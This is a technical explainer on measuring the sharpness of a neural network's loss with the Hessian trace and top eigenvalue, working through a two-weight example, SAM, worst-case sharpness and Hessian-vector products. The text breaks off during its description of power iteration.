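# Measuring the sharpness of a neural network's loss with the Hessian trace and top eigenvalue, and where the two measures mislead

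## Loss landscapes, curvature and flat minima

The sharpness of a neural network's loss is how much the network's error on its training data rises when its weights change slightly. Flatness is the opposite. Researchers commonly measure sharpness with the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights.

A neural network computes an output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the training loss is the average misfit over those examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

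L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ is the list of weights, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th of n examples, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them.

The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. This loss landscape has as many horizontal directions as the network has weights, though a drawing shows only two. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate scales each step. A minimum is a point where the gradient is zero and no small step lowers the loss.

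The purpose of lowering training loss is to get low loss on unseen data. The generalization gap is the loss on unseen data minus the loss on training data. A network that has memorized its training examples, including their noise, can have a training loss near zero and a large gap.

### A network with two weights

A very small network shows all the quantities at once. It has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both, so its output is abx. There is a single training example, x = 1 with correct answer y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

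L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). The minima therefore form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Each branch is the level floor of a curved valley. Similarly, according to Huang and Deng, the lowest points of a network with far more weights than it needs typically form connected surfaces rather than isolated points.

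Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. With one weight it is the ordinary second derivative, large for a narrow bowl and small for a wide one. With many weights the second derivatives fill a square table, the Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. For the two-weight network the slopes are (ab − 1)b along a and (ab − 1)a along b. Differentiating each of them again gives b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both remaining places. At any minimum ab = 1, so

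H = [[b², 1], [1, a²]].

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular directions along which the loss, to second order, curves like a parabola. The curvature along each of these directions is an eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves upward in that direction, a negative one means that it curves downward, and zero means that it has no curvature. The spectrum is the full set of eigenvalues, as many as there are weights.

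The eigenvalues of this 2 × 2 Hessian add up to its trace, a² + b², and multiply to its determinant, a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is a² + b². The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which points along the valley floor, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which points straight up the valley wall.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The Hessian trace is therefore a kind of total curvature. The top eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. The operator norm is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so the operator norm equals λmax. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the trace and λmax are both 2.

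Moving a distance r along a direction with curvature λ should raise the loss by about ½λr². At (1, 1), the curvature up the valley wall is 2, so a step of length 0.1 in that direction should raise the loss by about 0.01. The actual increase is 0.0107. A step of the same length along the valley floor raises the loss by only 0.0000125. This increase isn't zero because the floor bends and a straight step leaves it.

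The trace and λmax coincide here only because a single eigenvalue is nonzero. In general, for a network with d weights whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, λmax lies between trace/d and the trace. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) uses this bound to justify the trace as a stand-in for λmax. The range is narrow when d = 2, but when d is in the billions, the bound by itself barely constrains λmax.

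Negative eigenvalues can also make the trace misleading, because they cancel positive ones. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) calls the trace a valid indicator of sharpness where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that every eigenvalue is above zero. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues cancel completely at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. The Hessian there is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so its trace is 0 even though the loss curves upward along one eigenvector and downward along the other.

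Several papers use this network or a close relative, and their numbers do not all match. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) treats any loss that depends only on the product of two weights, and proves that at a minimum both the trace and λmax equal the sum of the squared weights times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the product. That second derivative is 1 here, so both equal a² + b², as above. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani et al., 2024) omits the factor of ½ in the loss, so its trace at (1, 1) is 4 instead of 2. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters et al., 2022) keeps the ½ and derives the same Hessian as above, written in terms of Q = a² − b². It gives the nonzero eigenvalue as 2√(Q² + 4), which would also be 4 at (1, 1). This appears to be a mistake, since the diagonal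 of the paper's matrix adds up to √(Q² + 4), which is 2 at that point.

### The flat minimum of 1997

The idea that flatness matters for unseen data goes back to the 1990s. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings over which the error hardly changes. They called a weight setting an acceptable minimum if its error was within a fixed tolerance, and required a flat minimum to consist of acceptable minima that all compute nearly the same function.

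They wanted such a region because its weights can be described in fewer bits. The weights at a sharp minimum must be specified to many digits, while many of those at a flat minimum can be rough. Suppose a sender has to transmit one weight, w, to a receiver, and the network tolerates an error of up to Δw in it. The sender starts with an interval that covers every possible value, cuts it in half, and writes 1 or 0 to record which half contains w. The sender repeats this with that half until the remaining interval fits between w − Δw and w + Δw. Each halving adds one bit to the message. A weight that needs a precision of 0.001 takes about ten more bits than a weight that needs a precision of 1, because ten halvings shrink an interval by a factor of 1,024. The total number of bits is the sum of −log₂ Δw over all the weights, plus a constant.

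The minimum description length principle links short descriptions to good predictions. It favours the model that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. A network that takes few bits to describe is simple in this sense, and has less room to store chance details of its training set. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a Bayesian argument for the same conclusion. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that this argument rests on strong assumptions and approximations, and that rescaling the weights can change a network's flatness without changing its outputs.

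The description length in this argument depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, while the trace sums the curvatures themselves and λmax keeps only the largest. If the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature hᵢ along weight i and no interaction between the weights, moving weight i by Δ from the minimum raises the loss by ½hᵢΔ². The tolerance for a fixed rise is therefore proportional to 1/√hᵢ, and specifying the weight to that tolerance takes ½ log₂ hᵢ bits plus a constant. Doubling the curvature along one weight always adds half a bit, but its effect on the trace ranges from negligible to dominant, depending on how large that curvature was relative to the others.

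The 1997 experiments tested a training method built on this idea. In one experiment, networks learned to sort noisy points into two classes from 200 training points. The lowest error rate any classifier could reach was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that rate. Ten networks that started from the same weights, but whose training also rewarded flatness, ended between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. The method had also switched off the irrelevant input and all but one of the hidden units, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from the smaller network.

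### What "sharpness" refers to, and why people measure it

Sharpness has no single agreed definition. Tahmasebi and colleagues write that the concept "lacks a precise definition in a general sense", and Dinh and colleagues found that its meaning varies slightly between works. In the simplest case, a loss curve with one weight, one can measure the curve's width at a fixed height above the minimum, which is the type of measure Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in 1997. One can also measure how much the loss rises within a fixed distance of the minimum, as Keskar and colleagues did in their experiments on large-batch training, or take the second derivative at the minimum. With many weights, the second derivative becomes the Hessian matrix, which has a spectrum of eigenvalues. To rank two minima, one has to reduce this spectrum to a single number, usually the trace or the operator norm.

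"Sharpness" can refer to either the Hessian's top eigenvalue, λmax, or its trace. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use "Hessian sharpness" for λmax, while *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* uses the name for the trace. A reported sharpness of 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

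People measure sharpness for three purposes. The oldest is to predict generalization. If flat minima go with small generalization gaps, researchers could use the training data alone to predict how well a network will do on new data. Huang and Deng call this idea a widely discussed heuristic, and Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with flatter solutions doing better in some settings and worse in others.

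Sharpness is also measured to judge whether training is stable. Suppose the weights are a distance e from a minimum, along a direction with curvature λ. The slope there is λe, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − ηλ)e. If ηλ is greater than 2, the factor is below −1, and each step lands on the opposite side of the valley and farther up. As η increases, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first, so the limit on the learning rate is 2/λmax. For the two-weight network near (1, 1), the limit is 1. At a learning rate of 1.1, the factor is −1.2, and a small error across the valley grows by about 20% per step until a parabola no longer describes the loss well.

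Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this limit in language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Training normally begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak, but they cut the warmup to 16 steps. In every run the loss stalled around the end of the warmup, and larger peak learning rates produced higher spikes. The top eigenvalues of the Hessian were very high in the first steps and then fell steeply, which is consistent with the learning rate having risen while the landscape was still too sharp for it. The match is not exact, because these models trained with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, so the limit depends on the curvature after that scaling.

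The remaining purpose of measuring sharpness is to judge how much noise the weights can tolerate. This matters when engineers quantize a model, rounding its weights to a coarse grid to save memory. If the grid spacing is δ and the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, each weight's error has variance δ²/12. *TPV* (2025) shows that, for a network with a single output and squared loss that fits its data closely, the resulting variance in the network's predictions is about δ²/12 times the Hessian trace. At (1, 1), a grid spacing of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.0017, which means a typical error of 0.04 in an output that should be 1.

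Another way to measure sharpness is to add noise to the weights and see how much the loss rises. In *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026), the researchers added random noise, scaled to the size of each weight matrix, to all the weights of a standard GPT model and of nGPT, a variant with normalized weights. The standard model's held-out loss rose 3.5 times as fast as nGPT's. The researchers expect quantization to harm nGPT less for the same reason.

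*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports that a model can have a λmax close to zero and still degrade catastrophically when its weights are rounded to 4-bit integers. Second derivatives describe how the loss responds to very small changes to the weights, and rounding to 4 bits is a larger change. A low λmax also does not guarantee a low trace, which can be up to 100 million times as large as λmax in a model with 100 million weights.

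## Worst-case sharpness and its two second-order substitutes

The trace and λmax are substitutes for a more direct measurement, which is to move the weights and see how far the loss rises. The most cautious form of that measurement is worst-case sharpness, the largest rise that any disturbance of a given size can cause. If w is the list of weights and ε is a disturbance, meaning a list of changes with one entry per weight, then

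worst-case sharpness = max [L(w + ε) − L(w)] over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

The length ‖ε‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ε, and the experimenter chooses the radius ρ. The definition contains no derivatives, so it applies at any setting of the weights and at any radius. Average-case sharpness replaces the maximum with the mean over random disturbances.

For the two-weight network at (1, 1), one can find the maximum by checking every direction on a circle. With ρ = 0.1, the worst disturbance adds 0.0707 to both weights and raises the loss by 0.0107. Checking every direction is infeasible for a network with millions of weights.

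### The cost of an exact maximum

The search has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Even if it tries only one step up and one step down for each weight, a network with 100 weights has about 10³⁰ combinations to test. Evaluating the loss at each w + ε takes a full pass over the training data.

Practical searches therefore use projected gradient ascent. They start from a small disturbance, compute the gradient, step uphill, and shrink the disturbance back to length ρ whenever it grows longer. The problem is non-convex, so there can be several peaks, and the search can stop at one that isn't the highest. On the circle of radius 0.1, the two-weight network has a peak of 0.0107 where both weights are raised and another of 0.0093 where both are lowered. A search that starts on the side of the lower peak stops there, 13% short of the true maximum.

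The value at any disturbance within the radius is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a search that stops early or on the wrong peak can underestimate the maximum by an unknown amount. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient ascent with automatic step sizes, and found that 20 steps were typically enough for it to converge, though a search can also converge on a lower peak. To reduce the computation per step, they measured sharpness on batches of 256 examples and averaged the results. Because each batch has its own worst disturbance, the average is at least as large as the worst-case sharpness for all the data together.

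How hard it is to maximize a quadratic function over a region depends on the region's shape. If each weight may change by at most a fixed amount, the region is a box. Maximizing a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) states this result for minimizing a quadratic that curves downward in at least one direction, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. A bowl-shaped quadratic reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners.

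Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019), in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints*, showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the rank of the matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is fixed. This is little help for networks, because the method solves on the order of n^(2r−1) linear programs for n variables and rank r, or about 10¹¹⁴ for a million weights and a rank of 10.

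The quadratic problem is tractable over a ball, where only the total length of the disturbance is limited. Hazan and Koren (2014), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems*, gave an algorithm that approximates the maximum in time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix. Computing a top eigenvector takes about as long, and the two problems are the same when the quadratic has no linear term. None of these results establishes how hard it is to maximize a network's actual loss, which is not quadratic.

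### Keskar and colleagues' search in a box

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues made an early and influential attempt at the direct search in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They wanted to know why networks do worse on unseen data when each training step averages the gradient over a large batch of examples instead of a small one. They suspected that large batches lead to sharper minima, but considered the Hessian's eigenvalues too computationally demanding to compute, so they searched for the largest nearby loss.

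Their region was a box in which weight xᵢ could change by up to s(|xᵢ| + 1), with s equal to 0.001 or 0.0005. They reported

100 × (largest loss found in the box − L) / (1 + L),

where L is the loss at the undisturbed weights. The search was ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer for problems with a limit on each variable. They stopped at ten because each evaluation of the full loss was so costly, which makes their values lower bounds. To check that a high value did not come from a tiny part of the weight space, they repeated the search inside random subspaces of 100 dimensions.

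They applied the measure to six networks, two fully connected (F1 and F2) and four convolutional (C1 to C4). The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained each network from five random starting points with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of 10% of the training data. The table gives the means for s = 0.001, with the small-batch value first in each pair.

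| Network | Data | Test accuracy, % | Sharpness, all weights | Sharpness, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.23 / 205.14 | 0.11 / 9.22 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.39 / 310.64 | 0.29 / 23.63 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.58 / 707.23 | 2.18 / 137.25 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.68 / 925.32 | 0.95 / 25.09 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.85 / 258.75 | 17.02 / 236.03 |
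| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.83 / 421.84 | 6.05 / 72.99 |

In every row, the large-batch network is sharper and less accurate on the test data. For C2, the sharpness is 8.68 with small batches and 925.32 with large ones. C2 classified 99.99% of its training examples correctly, so its training loss was presumably close to zero. If so, a sharpness of 925 means that the disturbance raised the loss by about 9.25. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the disturbed network was far worse than guessing, although no weight moved by much more than a thousandth unless it was large to begin with.

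Such small changes add up because the box lets all the weights move at once. With a million weights, a corner of this box is at least 1 away from the centre. Sharpness values for a box and a ball are therefore not comparable, even when the numbers that set their sizes are similar.

A larger increase in sharpness doesn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. F1's sharpness rose by a factor of 167 and its accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while C3's sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and its accuracy fell by 3.13 points.

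The results for s = 0.0005 also show that these values don't measure curvature alone. Halving s halves the width of the box in every direction, so if the loss were a quadratic bowl and the search were exact, the value would fall by a factor of 4. Across the six networks and two batch sizes, the full-space values fell by factors between 1.5 and 5.3. Keskar and colleagues related their measure to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian only for a small enough box. These ratios suggest that for some of the networks the box was too large, the search was too short, or the gradient was not yet zero.

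They also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the dimensions, and was relatively flat in most other directions. A maximum reflects this steep rise however small the subspace is, but a mean over random directions can largely average it out.

### One step in place of a search

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights with low worst-case loss in the surrounding ball. SAM has to re-estimate the worst disturbance at every training step, so even a ten-iteration search would be too slow. Foret and colleagues replaced the search with a single step.

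They approximated the loss near w by its slope alone, L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε, where g is the gradient and gᵀε is the sum of the products of matching entries. Among disturbances of length ρ, the one that maximizes this expression is

ε = ρ g / ‖g‖,

which points straight along the gradient and has a predicted rise of ρ‖g‖. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: gᵀε can never exceed ‖g‖‖ε‖, and equals it only when the two vectors are parallel and point the same way.

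SAM moves the weights by this ε, computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. In one of their comparisons, SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

The rise in loss along SAM's step estimates worst-case sharpness with little compute, but the estimate can be far too low. For example, the loss L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) is steep along x and shallow along y. At the point (0.0001, 0.1) the gradient is (0.01, 0.1), which lies mostly along the shallow direction. A step of length 0.1 along this gradient raises the loss by 0.020, while a step of the same length along x raises it by 0.501. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero and has no direction. Huang and colleagues set SAM's disturbance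 to zero in that case, so for the two-weight network at (1, 1) the estimate would be 0 instead of 0.0107.

The second gradient points closer to the worst direction. In the valley example it is (1.005, 0.1995), five times as large along x as along y. For a quadratic loss, moving a distance ρ along g multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the components with the largest λ grow by the largest factor. A step of length 0.1 from the original point along the second gradient raises the loss by 0.484, close to the maximum.

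Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, observed the same tendency when they plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 image classifier during training. They also found that the direction is often inaccurate and that its quality varies widely during training. In simulations on a function of two variables, a second ascent step could make the direction worse, because the ascent path curves and the last gradient then points the wrong way when applied at the starting point. Their alternative, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions within a plane and picks the direction with the highest loss. XSAM repeats this test only occasionally, so training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took only 2.43 hours instead of 2.40.

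SAM nevertheless lowers λmax under some conditions, though its derivation doesn't explain why. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) analysed networks whose minima form a connected surface, in the limit of small ρ and small learning rates. They proved that exactly minimizing the loss after a step along the gradient would favour minima whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is low. The valley example suggests why. At some points close to a minimum, the gradient lies along the shallowest curved direction, so the loss after the step barely depends on the curvature of the steep direction.

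SAM doesn't minimize that loss exactly, because it ignores how the step changes with the weights. Wen and colleagues showed that when each update uses all the training data, SAM's updates gradually turn the gradient toward the top eigenvector, after which λmax falls. With one example per update, SAM reduces the trace instead. The alignment comes from SAM's update rule, so the one-step estimate may still be poor for a network trained by another method.

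### Deriving λmax and the trace

The one-step approximation keeps only the slope. Keeping the curvature as well gives the second-order expansion

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε,

and both substitutes follow from it.

At a minimum, g = 0 and only the curvature term remains. Let c₁, c₂, … be the components of ε along the eigenvectors of H. The predicted rise is then

½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …),

and the squares c₁² + c₂² + … add up to at most ρ². Moving some of this total from a direction with a lower eigenvalue to one with a higher eigenvalue always increases the rise, so the worst disturbance puts all of it along the top eigenvector:

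worst-case sharpness ≈ ½ρ²λmax.

*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) uses this form to connect λmax with SAM's objective. Dinh and colleagues replaced the box in Keskar and colleagues' measure with a ball and obtained the corresponding expression, ½ρ²‖H‖/(1 + L), where ‖H‖ is the operator norm.

For the trace, the disturbance is random. Draw each entry of ε independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope term gᵀε averages to zero, since each entry is as likely to be positive as negative. The curvature term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ over all pairs of weights. When i and j differ, εᵢεⱼ averages to zero, and when they are the same it averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

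mean rise ≈ ½σ² tr(H).

The distribution need not be Gaussian, because the derivation uses only the mean, the variance and the absence of correlation between entries. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, make the approximation exact for a network with zero training loss by adding a remainder that depends on how much the Hessian changes between the original and disturbed weights.

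The two-weight network at (1, 1) has λmax = 2 and trace 2, so one can check both formulas:

| Disturbance | Exact rise | Exact value at 0.1 | Substitute | Value at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, length ρ | ½[(1 + ρ/√2)² − 1]² | 0.0107 | ½ρ²λmax = ρ² | 0.0100 |
| Mean, Gaussian noise of variance σ² | σ² + σ⁴/2 | 0.01005 | ½σ² tr(H) = σ² | 0.0100 |

If the noise adds u to one weight and v to the other, the product of the weights changes by u + v + uv. The mean square of this change is 2σ² + σ⁴, and the exact mean loss is half of that, σ² + σ⁴/2.

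The second-order substitute for the worst case is about 7% too low, while the one for the mean is off by 0.5%. The loss rises by 0.0107 on one side of the valley and 0.0093 on the other, but a quadratic is symmetric and gives 0.0100 for both. The maximum always takes the higher side, whereas the two errors nearly cancel in the mean. At larger distances, the expansion can fail for both the maximum and the mean.

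The radius ρ limits the length of the whole disturbance, while the noise level σ is the typical change in a single weight. Across d weights, the noise has a length of about σ√d, so in a network with 100 million weights, σ = 0.01 gives a length of about 100. Setting σ = ρ/√d makes the lengths match, and the mean rise becomes ½ρ² × tr(H)/d, which is the worst-case formula with the average eigenvalue in place of the largest. Andriushchenko and colleagues write ρ for both quantities, so for the same ρ, their formulas ½ρ²λmax and ½ρ²tr(H) describe disturbances of very different lengths.

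### When the gradient is not zero

Real training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. The trace formula is unaffected, because the slope term averages out wherever the weights are. In the worst case the slope term remains, and at small radii it is the larger one, since it shrinks in proportion to ρ while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to ρ². Kaur and colleagues give an upper limit on the rise within the second-order approximation:

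worst-case sharpness ≤ ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λmax.

The slope term exceeds the curvature term whenever ρ is less than 2‖g‖/λmax.

Moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) shows the effect. The loss there is only 0.005, the gradient has length 0.149, and λmax is 2.31. The table compares the exact worst case with the two terms.

| Radius ρ | Exact worst case | Slope term ρ‖g‖ | Curvature term ½ρ²λmax |
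|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0272 | 0.0149 | 0.0115 |
| 0.01 | 0.00160 | 0.00149 | 0.00012 |

At the smaller radius, the worst case is about 14 times the value predicted from λmax alone. Reducing the radius makes the expansion more accurate but makes λmax a worse substitute, so estimating worst-case sharpness from λmax also requires the length of the gradient. The mean rise under Gaussian noise at the same point is ½σ²tr(H) + σ⁴/2, so for σ = 0.1 the trace formula is off by 0.00005, the same error as at the minimum.

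Slope and curvature also combine to determine the worst direction. Within the second-order approximation, Huang and colleagues give the worst disturbance as

ε = (μI − H)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a number above λmax, whose value makes ε exactly ρ long. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this divides the gradient's component by μ − λ. For a small radius μ is very large, the divisions are nearly equal, and ε points along the gradient as in SAM. As the radius grows, μ comes down toward λmax and the top eigenvector takes over. The formula needs a separate treatment when the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector. An exact minimum is one such case, and there ε is the top eigenvector itself.

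A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum either. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LLaMA-3 with about a billion weights using quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for rounding by computing its loss with rounded weights. They trained it at precisions from 1 to 4 bits and estimated the spectrum of its Hessian. The weights settled near saddle points, where the Hessian had similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. After 80,000 steps at 3 bits, 41% of the eigenvalues were within 0.001 of zero, up from 7% at the start.

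The formula ½ρ²λmax still holds at a saddle point, since the worst disturbance has no component along the directions that curve downward. The operator norm is less reliable there because it may be the magnitude of a negative eigenvalue, which corresponds to a direction in which the loss falls. The trace still gives the mean rise, but positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in it, so a trace near zero at a saddle point is not evidence of flatness.

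Li and colleagues report that the length of the gradient in these models settled at between 0.1% and 1% of the weight vector's length, and that the largest eigenvalues at 2 bits had a magnitude of about 2. With λmax = 2, the threshold 2‖g‖/λmax equals ‖g‖. By these figures, λmax is the main influence on the worst case only for disturbances longer than 0.1% to 1% of the weight vector's length.

### Choosing between the two numbers

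When the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the two numbers constrain each other:

λmax ≤ tr(H) ≤ rank(H) × λmax.

The upper limit on the trace holds because the rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, none of which exceeds λmax.

The Hessian's rank can be far smaller than the number of weights. For a network with one output that fits n training examples exactly under squared loss, the Hessian is a sum of n matrices of rank 1, so its rank is at most n. With 1,000 examples, the trace is therefore at most 1,000 times λmax, however many weights the network has. Larger training sets and more outputs raise this limit.

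Within these limits, the two measures can rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. Suppose both networks are at a minimum of the loss. Network A's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100, network B's has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. A worst-case disturbance of length 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.5 and B's by 0.005. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in every weight raises A's loss by 0.5 on average and B's by 5. A is therefore sharper by λmax, which determines the worst-case increase, and B is sharper by the trace, which determines the average increase under noise.

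λmax suits questions about the steepest direction. The main practical one is how large a learning rate can be. By the limit of 2/λmax, gradient descent can use a learning rate of up to 0.02 on A and up to 2 on B. λmax also suits questions about deliberate interference, where someone can choose the disturbance that does the most damage.

The trace suits disturbances that don't depend on the shape of the loss, such as rounding the weights. If rounding to a grid of spacing δ produces independent errors of variance δ²/12, the expected rise in loss is δ²/24 times the trace. For δ = 0.1, that is about 0.04 for A and 0.42 for B.

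This expected rise is an average over many possible sets of errors, but rounding a particular network produces only one set, and the resulting rise may differ from the average. For Gaussian noise in a quadratic bowl, the standard deviation of the rise divided by its mean is √2 × √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ, which is 141% for network A and 4.5% for network B. The trace therefore predicts the rise from a single set of errors well only when the curvature is spread across many directions.

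PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a network with random noise in its weights, also link the trace to generalization. In a common form, the noisy network's expected loss on unseen data is at most its expected training loss plus a penalty, which grows with ‖w‖²/σ² and shrinks as the training set grows. By the derivation above, the noisy training loss is about L(w) + ½σ²tr(H), and *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) likewise identifies the trace with the bound's noise term. At a flatter minimum, σ can be larger for the same increase in training loss, which lowers the penalty. Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a bound that contains the worst-case loss, but Wen and colleagues point out that the proof uses the average case and brings in the maximum only as a looser upper limit. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) derives a bound that depends explicitly on the trace and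 reports that its values match the scale of observed generalization gaps. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds cover only the noisy network; extending them to the network without noise takes further work.

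## Estimating the top eigenvalue and the trace

For a network with two weights, one can write out the Hessian and compute its trace and top eigenvalue directly. But the number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so a network with 150 million weights, which is small for a language model, has a Hessian with 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up about 90 petabytes, or about 45 if only one entry of each symmetric pair is stored. *Why HVP, not full H*, a page in the documentation of the Python library pytorch-hessian-eigenthings, gives about 200 petabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, but at 4 bytes per entry the correct figure is about 200 exabytes, a thousand times larger.

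One can estimate both λmax and the trace from products of the Hessian with chosen vectors, without forming the matrix itself. Each product takes little more computation than a gradient.

### Hessian-vector products

Let v be a list of numbers with one entry per weight. If the weights move a short distance r along v, the gradient becomes

∇L(w + rv) = ∇L(w) + rHv + terms of order r²,

so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. One could compute two gradients and divide their difference by r, a shortcut that is useful for some large language models, but rounding errors grow as r shrinks. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute Hv exactly by differentiating each step of the gradient computation with respect to r. Current software typically uses an equivalent formula, which Pearlmutter credits to Werbos:

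Hv = ∇(∇L · v).

The dot product ∇L · v is a single number, the sum of gⱼvⱼ over all the weights. Its derivative with respect to weight i, with v held constant, is the sum of Hᵢⱼvⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. To get Hv, a program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result.

For the two-weight network and v = (1, 0), the dot product of the gradient and v is (ab − 1)b. Its derivatives are b² along a and 2ab − 1 along b. Both equal 1 at (1, 1), so Hv = (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian. The gradient is zero at this point, so the program has to differentiate the gradient's formula rather than its value. In PyTorch, create_graph=True keeps the formula available.

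Computing a Hessian-vector product takes roughly as much work as computing a gradient plus one more backward pass, the part of a gradient computation that works back from the loss to the weights. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square. In an ICLR Blogposts benchmark of several network architectures in JAX and PyTorch, these products were not much more demanding to compute than gradients.

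The Hessian of an average loss is the average of the per-example Hessians, so a program can compute Hv batch by batch and add up the results. It has to finish the sum before multiplying again because, as *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) points out, multiplying twice by each batch's own Hessian and averaging the results does not give H²v. The program should also detach each product from the computation graph before reusing it as the next v, or the software will start to compute third derivatives.

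### Power iteration

The simplest way to get the top eigenvalue is to multiply by H repeatedly:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Record vᵀHv, the dot product of v and Hv, as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
4. Replace v with Hv/‖Hv‖ and return to step 2.

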